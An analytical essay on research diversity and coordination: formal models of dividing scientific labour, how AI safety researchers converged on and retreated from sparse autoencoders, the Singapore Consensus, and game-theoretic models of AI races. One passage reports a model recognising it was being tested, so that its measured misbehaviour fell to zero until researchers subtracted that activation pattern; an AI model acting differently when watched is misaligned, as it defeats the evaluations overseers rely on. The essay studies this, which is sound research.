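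The team used a language model to place each paper at a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects are close together, and then measured how wide an area a batch of papers covered. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63 percent less area than batches of papers that did not. This compares two kinds of papers, and those using AI made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much.

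The study still shows how individual and collective interests can diverge. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, although AI may not have been the cause. The AI users' work clustered in areas with plenty of data, and funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact explained almost none of this clustering. If researchers can advance their careers by going where a tool works best, a field may neglect questions the tool handles badly without anyone deciding that those questions are unimportant.

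### How many people should work on the second-best idea?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if some of its members pursue a theory or method that all of them consider less promising.

Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem and can use method A or method B. If *n* people work on a method, it succeeds with probability 0.8*n*/(*n* + 20) for A and 0.5*n*/(*n* + 20) for B. A is therefore more likely to succeed with the same number of people, but each extra person adds less than the one before. The methods succeed or fail independently, and the field needs only one success.

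| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| 90 | 10 | 65% | 17% | 71% |
| 68 | 32 | 62% | 31% | 74% |
| 50 | 50 | 57% | 36% | 72% |

The field does best with 32 people working on the inferior method. The first ten provide about two-thirds of the benefit, so a small minority can help a lot even when moving many more people to it would achieve little.

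If researchers each wanted to use the method most likely to succeed, they would all choose A. Kitcher observed that less noble motives can help. A researcher who wants credit may prefer B because she would share it with fewer people. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who led the small group that kept working on neural networks in the 2000s, later shared the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize.

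Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, only the first to make a discovery gets the credit. Suppose, in the example, that the researchers behind the first successful method share the credit equally, and that if both methods succeed, either is equally likely to be first. People would keep switching until 74 were on A and 26 were on B. The field's chance of success would be 73 percent, very close to the highest possible. If every successful method earned full credit, even when it came second, only 66 people would work on A. Strevens argues that the priority rule is right to draw more people to the promising method, because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

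The priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, spreads researchers across different approaches only if they can wait for the final discovery. That is hard in AI because so much of the credit goes to benchmark records.

### Can researchers share too much?

A field can also lose a good method because everyone hears the same discouraging result. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) uses computer simulations of researchers who repeatedly choose whichever of two methods they think is better, and who learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner than less connected groups, but were more likely to agree on the worse method.

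A simplified example shows how sharing results can lead laboratories to abandon a better method. Everyone knows that method A works half the time. Method B works 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Ten laboratories try B once each, share their results, and go back to A for good if fewer than half the trials succeed. This happens about 17 percent of the time, and then nobody learns any more about B. If the laboratories instead form two groups of five that don't communicate, each group is more likely to give up on B, but both do so only 10 percent of the time. Otherwise at least one group continues with B and can later show the other how well it works.

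*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses research into the cause of stomach ulcers as its historical example. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

The effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning few researchers, small experiments or very little difference between the methods. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable and reached the answer faster. Likewise, in the simplified example, if each laboratory runs ten trials instead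 of one, the chance that the whole field wrongly abandons B falls below 2 percent, so separating the groups would help little. Zollman found that stubborn researchers can also preserve variety, but that a group both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

Most AI experiments are cheap enough for many people to repeat, so sharing them openly probably does little harm. But perhaps only one or two groups will ever train an unusual design at the size of a leading model, so a single widely reported failure could end interest in it, much as the 1954 study ended interest in bacteria. Company secrecy is unlikely to help, since companies can still see and imitate one another's products.

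### Why innovators neglect alternatives

The economist Daron Acemoglu gives a reason to expect too little variety even when nobody misjudges the evidence. In his model, from *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), innovators can improve either the technology people use now or an alternative that people may need later. Improving the current technology earns money immediately, but an innovator who improves the alternative has to wait, and in the meantime a competitor may build on the work and replace it.

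Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that customers will start to need the alternative, and a 30 percent chance that a competitor will supersede the innovator's version. The need will arise first about a quarter of the time, so an improvement worth $10 million once people need it is worth about $2.5 million to the innovator, before allowing for the delay. Society still benefits when a competitor takes over, because the competitor's version includes the earlier improvement. A company would therefore reject the project if it cost $4 million, although society might gain from it.

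Acemoglu thinks a diverse group of researchers can partly correct this, because some will work on the alternative out of interest or conviction even if it doesn't pay. If AI companies hire most new PhDs and give them similar goals, researchers' work may become less varied. But his model assumes that people will eventually need the alternative. If the current approach to AI always meets their needs, companies are right to neglect its rivals.

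### The argument over unification

Concentration also has large advantages, because improvements to the same method can build on one another. If ten teams each make one method 5 percent better and the gains compound, the method becomes about 63 percent better, whereas ten teams working on different methods would produce ten methods that are each 5 percent better. Sharing a method makes results easier to compare and lets everyone use the same software. Hao and colleagues, who worry about narrowing, acknowledge that overlapping work can help scientists check results and find practical solutions sooner. Klinger and colleagues say that some of the variety they measured could come from inertia, or from academics who lacked the skills or equipment to adopt better methods.

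Fishman and Hancox-Li are more sceptical in *Should attention be all we need?* (2022). They treat the rise of deep learning and then of the transformer as two waves of unification in machine learning. Many researchers welcomed the second wave, partly because those working on images could now easily read papers about language.

Scientists often see unification as a virtue. Physicists have good reason to look for a few laws that cover many phenomena, because all matter consists of the same particles and is subject to the same forces. Fishman and Hancox-Li ask whether AI researchers have a similar reason. They might if artificial networks and human brains shared the same underlying structure, since one kind of network could then be the right model for everything a mind does.

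The history of neural networks gives little support to this idea, because researchers have consistently chosen what worked over what resembled a brain. In the 1980s they had a training method that resembled learning in the brain, but they preferred back-propagation because it was more efficient. The transformer had no biological inspiration, yet it now often outperforms vision networks based on studies of the visual cortex. Real neurons transform their inputs before adding them together, and few programmers have imitated this, although it would often take only one changed line of code.

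This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the transformer must be the right design because brains work in a similar way, but a weaker one to an engineer who uses transformers because they perform well on many tasks. Fishman and Hancox-Li also warn that unification could make the field dependent on its early choices, make its systems harder to understand, and concentrate power. These risks are real, but the field has to weigh them against the benefits of improving one method together.

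### What would make the field too narrow

The two sides disagree partly about what an additional researcher contributes. In Kitcher's example, variety helps because each person added to method A contributes less than the one before. Suppose instead that a method's chance of success rises with the square of the number of people working on it, and that A's chance is 80 percent when all 100 work on it. Moving 32 of them to B then cuts the field's chance of success to about 40 percent. Large AI projects may be like this at first, since half a training run is of little use. But returns seem to diminish once a project is very large. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues reported, a company that moved a tenth of its computation to another method would raise its main model's loss by only about half a percent. Its managers might still refuse, because a small difference in loss can matter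 to customers and a competitor might not do the same.

The value of variety also depends on whether the methods would fail for different reasons. If B could succeed only when A did, the best split in the table would give the field a 62 percent chance, which is worse than putting everyone on A. A dozen variations on the transformer may therefore protect the field less than one approach that learns in a different way. Topic counts don't measure whether methods would fail for different reasons, which is the main reason to be cautious about treating growth in new subjects as evidence of healthy variety.

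Whether AI research is too narrow also depends on how quickly researchers could revive a neglected method if they needed it. Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating the level of activity below which a research topic can't sustain itself. A topic may easily reach that level in published papers. Stanford HAI counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, and 1 percent of that is nearly 2,600, far more than the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio could have written in a year. Large experiments are much scarcer, and a few companies run nearly all of them. AI research is therefore more likely to be too narrow in what it tests at full scale than in what it publishes. A university group can study an unusual method for years without being able to find out whether it would work in a model as large as the leading ones.

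## How do AI safety researchers settle on shared agendas?

Technical AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Their field is much smaller than AI research as a whole, so a single funder or well-known team can influence a larger share of it. Safety researchers have the same reasons to follow one another as other AI researchers, but fewer ways to find out that they are wrong, because the disasters that worry them most have not happened and no test directly measures how close anyone is to preventing them.

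### Funders, mentors and published agendas

Outside the companies, much of the money for safety research comes from a few philanthropic funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 technical research areas and expected to spend about $40 million. Applicants learn from such a list what the funder will pay for. Because most of the field reads it, they also learn what their colleagues are likely to work on, which makes the list a natural focal point.

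Fellowships have a similar effect on newcomers. The best-known one, MATS, places them with an experienced mentor for a few months. Because their time is so short, fellows have good reason to choose a question their mentor already cares about and a method that already has working software. Company safety teams attract imitators partly because they offer jobs and can study models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

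Ideas spread quickly through LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers post results, often before writing a paper, and criticize one another's work in the comments. Groups also publish joint agendas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists unsolved problems in the study of how models compute their answers. Its authors worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities including Harvard and MIT, so a student who picks a problem from the list knows that researchers at many possible employers think it worth solving. In another joint paper that year, researchers asked companies to keep models' written reasoning readable.

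### Where the people are

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, sorts a year of papers and posts into more than 70 agendas. Based on totals of its counts, about 29 percent of these papers and posts concern shaping or restraining a model's behaviour, mostly without looking inside it. Another 26 percent concern interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 24 percent concern tests of what models can or tend to do, and 8 percent are theory. These shares are approximate because some papers and posts appear under several agendas.

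For many agendas, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also estimates the number of full-time staff:

| Agenda | Outputs | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding: finding readable features inside a model | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering: working out a model's internal algorithms | 33 | 100–200 |
| Control: getting useful work safely from a model that may be working against its developers | 22 | 5–50 |
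| Natural abstractions: a theory of how different minds form the same concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety: how the brain produces social and moral instincts | 6 | 1–5 |
| Scientist AI: powerful models that predict but do not act | 2 | 1–10 |

The figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from the company AE Studio complained that three outputs listed in the entry on its work had made-up titles. Papers are also a poor measure of what companies do. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people train models to behave as intended, many more than work on any agenda in the table, though much of that training also makes the models more useful to customers.

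The review lists Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, as a funder of at least 19 agendas. Coefficient Giving also funded the review. The funder supports a wide range of work, but a change in its priorities would affect much of the field at once. The smallest agendas depend on so few people that a rejected grant or a job offer could end them.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding, the first agenda in the table, became the default project in interpretability between 2023 and 2025. When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things, and this is the practical problem that motivates sparse coding. One explanation is that the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list, with each concept stored as a direction, meaning a pattern across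 the whole list.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network trained to recover those directions. It converts the activations *x* into a much longer list *f* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, then uses *f* to reconstruct *x* as *x̂*. A common version minimizes ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ∑|*fᵢ*|. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance between them. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

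Fellows at MATS were among the first to try sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models, in 2023. That October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported thousands of readable features in a small model, and in 2024 the company reported finding such features in one of its commercial models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how they work. It also released a large free collection of trained SAEs, which made it much easier for other groups to start.

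The early results were a good reason to investigate the method. But SAEs also came with a convenient score, the quality of the reconstruction for a given number of active features. A newcomer could propose a new design, show that it improved the score and publish. Nobody knew how good the score had to be for an SAE to be useful for safety, because there was no list of the true features to compare with. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could deliver what it hoped for.

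By then, popularity had become an argument for the method. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of some negative findings, one commenter estimated that SAEs made up half of the field and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. But as in an information cascade, the number of researchers adds very little evidence if many of them adopted the method because of the same few results from Anthropic.

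### The negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to use SAEs to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful. Their baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that works much like Rosenblatt's perceptron and takes the model's activations as inputs. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the training prompts. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE features to handle the new prompts better than the probe, because it would be less likely to learn accidental quirks of the training prompts.

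The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of that gap. SAEs did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in punctuation, though the team thought it could have found these in other ways.

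In the same post, the team said it would give SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It said the experiment alone would not have justified this decision, and pointed to disappointing results elsewhere. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs even where SAEs had at first looked promising. Some of the same researchers had published a more hopeful post a few months earlier, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they described their new results as "substantially more negative". *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is not entirely independent confirmation, because two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote it.

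Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better detectors, so the experiment didn't test whether SAEs find the right features. He thought that if a simple classifier wins, people should often lower their opinion of interpretability in general. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he was relying on SAEs' whole record, and that useful applications would not be so hard to find if the method were as good as people had hoped. Marks's point about the single experiment seems right, but Nanda's argument is a good reason for a team to spend its time on something else.

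Later evidence supports the worry about the scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. On real models, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Researchers could therefore have improved their scores for years without learning whether the features they found were real.

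### After the announcement

SAE research did not collapse. The review counted 44 outputs for the year to November 2025, and most of that year came after the announcement. Nanda is an author of 12 of the works listed in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding*. Some of them were probably under way before March, and his team had said it would keep SAEs as a tool. Still, the list suggests how much one mentor can contribute to an agenda, and why his loss of enthusiasm would matter to a student choosing a project. She would learn from the announcement both that the method had disappointed and that a prominent supervisor now preferred other topics.

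Researchers had already built software, trained SAEs and developed expertise, so another SAE project required fewer resources than a project on something new. Some also still thought SAEs were useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model, which the negative results had not ruled out. If SAEs had owed their popularity only to an information cascade, a few public failures might have led researchers to abandon them quickly.

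Google DeepMind proposed a replacement at the end of November 2025. Under its "pragmatic" approach, researchers choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) presented the idea the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, as more than 300 researchers were gathering for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 30 to 60 full-time staff but only three outputs. One of these is the proposal itself, which appeared on the last day the review covered, so we can't tell from the entry how many people the proposal persuaded.

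In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding how networks work, citing progress in finding simpler circuits inside them. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argued that both camps had missed something. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposed judging the field by whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside it. None of these approaches has yet become the obvious choice for newcomers that SAEs were in 2024.

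### Should safety researchers study today's models?

The pragmatic approach strengthens an older criticism that safety researchers choose problems because they are tractable and involve current models, not because they matter most. The Shallow Review's figures are consistent with that criticism, but the review says the figures mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", so they may have missed much of the less tractable work.

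*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what the approach's small successes would add up to. It argues that a full understanding of networks could conceivably produce guarantees, such as certainty that a model is reporting its beliefs honestly, but sees no equivalent for the pragmatic approach. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that when a field claims to value both understanding and performance on tasks, only the work that beats the baselines survives. Developers might also change how they build AI, and methods for reading a transformer's activations may not transfer to a very different kind of system. The review found at most ten people working on an agenda that starts from this problem.

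The reply is that researchers who work on existing systems can find out when they are wrong. Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on some existing tests fell unexpectedly to zero, because the model had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. Researchers identified a pattern in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted this pattern, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best version of the pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

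Simple methods like this were already available. Another participant in the discussion with Marks recalled that MATS fellows found in 2023 that subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for another worked very well. They published the result only as a figure in a longer paper, at about the time SAEs were becoming popular. Researchers might have noticed it earlier if they had routinely compared every new method with simple ones.

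The dispute depends largely on how much researchers can learn about later models from today's, and on whether anyone can make progress on a hard problem without frequent feedback. Google DeepMind is sceptical of long projects without clear milestones and aims to know within about two weeks whether a new direction is working. The history of neural networks is a reason not to apply such a rule to everyone, since anyone judging them by results on the datasets of 2000 would have had reason to drop them. Jack Lindsey, who led the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful while exploring. Google DeepMind accepts that his way of working has succeeded and recommends its own approach for additional researchers, not for the whole field.

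### The Singapore Consensus

Everything described so far happened without anyone deciding what the whole field should do. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the most prominent attempt to agree on this deliberately. It came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organized in April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment.

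A second meeting in May 2026 produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The draft combined proposals from other reports, mainly the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. The organizers sent it to a steering committee of 14 people and to all participants, then revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity. The contributor list includes nobody from xAI or DeepSeek. Bengio also sits on the steering committee, so the agreement between the two reports partly reflects an overlap in the people behind them.

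The update adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also picks out three urgent topics: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and how to test and control models that resist oversight. But it does not rank the four areas, specify how much money each should get, or name any work that researchers should stop doing. Participants can agree on such a list fairly easily, since nobody's project loses priority or funding. A funder could cite it to support almost any mainstream proposal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach by marking which problems remain open because experts lack a consensus.

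The Singapore document is more selective about what competitors should share. It focuses on "areas of mutual interest", where a company gives up little by cooperating, such as standards for managing risk and some methods of evaluating it. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. In these areas, a shared list can help companies coordinate because each can see that its rivals' employees also think the work is worth doing together.

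There is little sign so far that the Consensus has changed what researchers do. Governments and companies came back for a second meeting, which suggests they found it useful. But Casper and Mindermann write that spending on capabilities still outpaces spending on safety, and that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Most of the topics on the list were already popular, so growth in them would be weak evidence of the document's influence. The fourth area is a better test. If its funding grows faster from 2026 than funding for comparable topics the document left out, the Consensus may have had some effect.

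## Is the race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game?

Casper and Mindermann believe developers could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had. If they are right, safety requires companies to use those methods as well as do better research, but precautions take time that a rival may spend getting ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He thought he would. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange to suggest that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

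That would make the race a stag hunt, but the answers fit a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The difference is that a company certain its rivals had stopped for good would also stop in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would carry on and take their customers.

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, slowing it requires changing the payoffs, for example with fines or by making sure that a company that races today loses something later. Promises and inspections achieve nothing by themselves. If the race is a stag hunt, the payoffs can stay as they are, and it may be enough for each company to learn that the others are ready to slow down.

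### A race in which full caution never pays

The best-known formal model is pessimistic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

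In one case, two teams have *e* = 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each can expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team whose rival chooses full safety does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. The rival's best reply is about 0.70, the best reply to that is about 0.62, and so on until both teams reach 0.5. Each can then expect a payoff of only 0.25, and the winner causes a disaster half the time. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

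This race resembles a prisoner's dilemma in that a team would cut corners on safety even if it knew its rival would be fully cautious. It isn't exactly one, though, because a team's best level of safety depends on its rival's.

The result assumes that only the first team wins and that the others mind losing almost as much as a disaster. If the two teams consider a rival's success half as good as their own (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety and the danger disappears. AI companies compete fiercely, but their managers would presumably rather be second in a functioning market than see a catastrophe, so *e* = 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, is an extreme case.

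### Which payoffs turn one game into the other

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make a company more likely to invest properly in safety. One is trust that the others will do the same. The other four concern payoffs: a larger benefit when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits its rivals' caution, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

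In the earlier example of two laboratories and a safety practice, each needed to be two-thirds sure that the other would adopt it. Any one of four one-point changes to the payoffs lowers that to one-half: joint adoption gives each laboratory 5 instead of 4, the lone adopter gets 1 instead of 0, the lone skipper gets 2 instead of 3, or joint skipping gives each laboratory 1 instead of 2.

If the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, only two of the four payoffs determine whether joint adoption is stable. Suppose a laboratory gets 4 if both adopt the practice and 5 if it alone skips it. Once its rival has adopted, it does better by skipping. Compensating a company that is cautious alone might persuade one laboratory to adopt, but joint adoption becomes stable only if someone makes it more rewarding or makes skipping alone less rewarding. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that drug companies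 don't compete by neglecting safety because regulators, courts and customers make them pay for more of the harm their products cause.

The analysis assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, because later entrants to a market can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and often do better. The rapid spread of reasoning models suggests that a lead may not last long enough to be worth much, which would make cooperation easier. But Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close, since a small saving on safety is then more likely to change who is ahead.

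They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider implausible but useful for studying a bad case. They warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A manager who often hears that every competitor will cut corners has less reason to trust them, and in a stag hunt that loss of trust could start the race.

### Two models of a race between states

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same distinction to governments. It responds to people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They usually argue that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must not be second.

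Katzke and Futerman accept that premise and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If a rival state also expects the winner to dominate, it may attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government. A state would therefore prefer not to build superintelligence if it were confident that its rival would not build it either. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

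One of their examples shows how much the decision to build a superintelligence depends on expectations about a rival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. If it put China's chance at 5 percent, it would hold back, even though its own risk of losing control would still be 10 percent.

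In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table describes a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make cooperation possible.

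This result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to win quickly, keep control and remain a democracy would put that payoff above 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt such confidence, but they can't rule out that some government will have it. The argument is also weaker for companies, which can't bomb one another's data centres, although they too could lose control of a system.

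*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, and varies how bad it would be to lose control of AI. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1. When the states are equally capable, losing safely is worth 0, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas give three ranges of *C*. Below about 1.6, racing is best whatever the other state does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, it is a stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each state does best to pause even if the other races. The optimistic result therefore assumes that states consider a catastrophe much worse than defeat.

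If one state is ahead, there may be no agreement that both would accept. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both states pause. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time.

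The model also depends on states having only two options. With equal states and *C* = 2, joint pausing gives each state 0.5. Racing against a pausing rival carries a 15 percent risk and gives 0.45, so neither state gains by breaking the pause. But a state that could take a 5 percent risk for a third of the speed advantage would get 0.53, and the pause would break down. States stop gaining from small cuts like this only when *C* reaches about 4. Roussel and colleagues list a third option among the extensions worth trying. That option matters a good deal for companies, which rarely choose between stopping and abandoning all caution but can easily shorten a round of testing by a week.

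### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In all these models, the players choose once, but companies make decisions continually and can react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models these ongoing decisions and reactions. It was published in September, shortly after several heads of AI companies had publicly supported pacing, which means advancing capability no faster than safety.

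In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that existing safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that never falls and may rise as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

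Before any disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate exp(*αAᵢ* − *βAⱼ*), where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, an advance of 0.01 in capability raises a firm's profits by about 2 percent and lowers its rival's by about 1 percent. Future profits are discounted at a rate *r*, which is 3 in the example below.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses the best time, if there is one, to slow down and wait for the other firm. Once level, the firms wait for the threshold if they are not too far above it, and then advance together at speed *g*.

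Whether either pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which are 0.5 and 1 with *g* = 1/2.

| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster in one unit of time at that rate | Which patterns are equilibria |
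|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 39% | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | 39% to 63% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Above 63% | Only pacing |

The units of time are abstract, so these percentages are not forecasts. When both firms slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 1 from the growth rate of its profits because its own product improves more slowly, but regains 0.5 because its rival's product does too. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile if it removes a hazard greater than 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 1, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is greater than 1. Between these two cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if its rival does the same, which makes the game a coordination game.

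Below the lower cutoff, both firms prefer the race, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. At an effective hazard of 0.4, each firm expects to earn more by racing than by pacing, even though they face about a 33 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. Better communication wouldn't help, because neither wants to slow down. The race may still be a mistake for the public, whose losses don't appear in the firms' profits.

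### Slowing down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. Two level firms at the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit rate if they pace together forever, and 0.345 if they race. But a firm can't get the higher payoff just by slowing down.

In their example, one firm is at the threshold and has a lead of 0.1. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, because it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead and ends up racing anyway. The same slowdown would give it about 0.370 if the rival also began to pace once the firms were level.

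The slowdown therefore lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.005 if its rival keeps racing and raises it by about 0.025 if its rival slows down too. The leader should slow down if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to do the same. That is far less trust than the two laboratories needed, which suggests that modest reassurance could sometimes end a race.

But pacing requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and a leader with a large advantage won't agree to that. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader at the threshold will wait only if its lead is less than about 0.29, the distance a firm covers in 0.29 units of time at full speed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader wants only to finish first and can relax once its lead is comfortable. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns more every day that it stays ahead,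 which seems closer to the truth for companies selling models.

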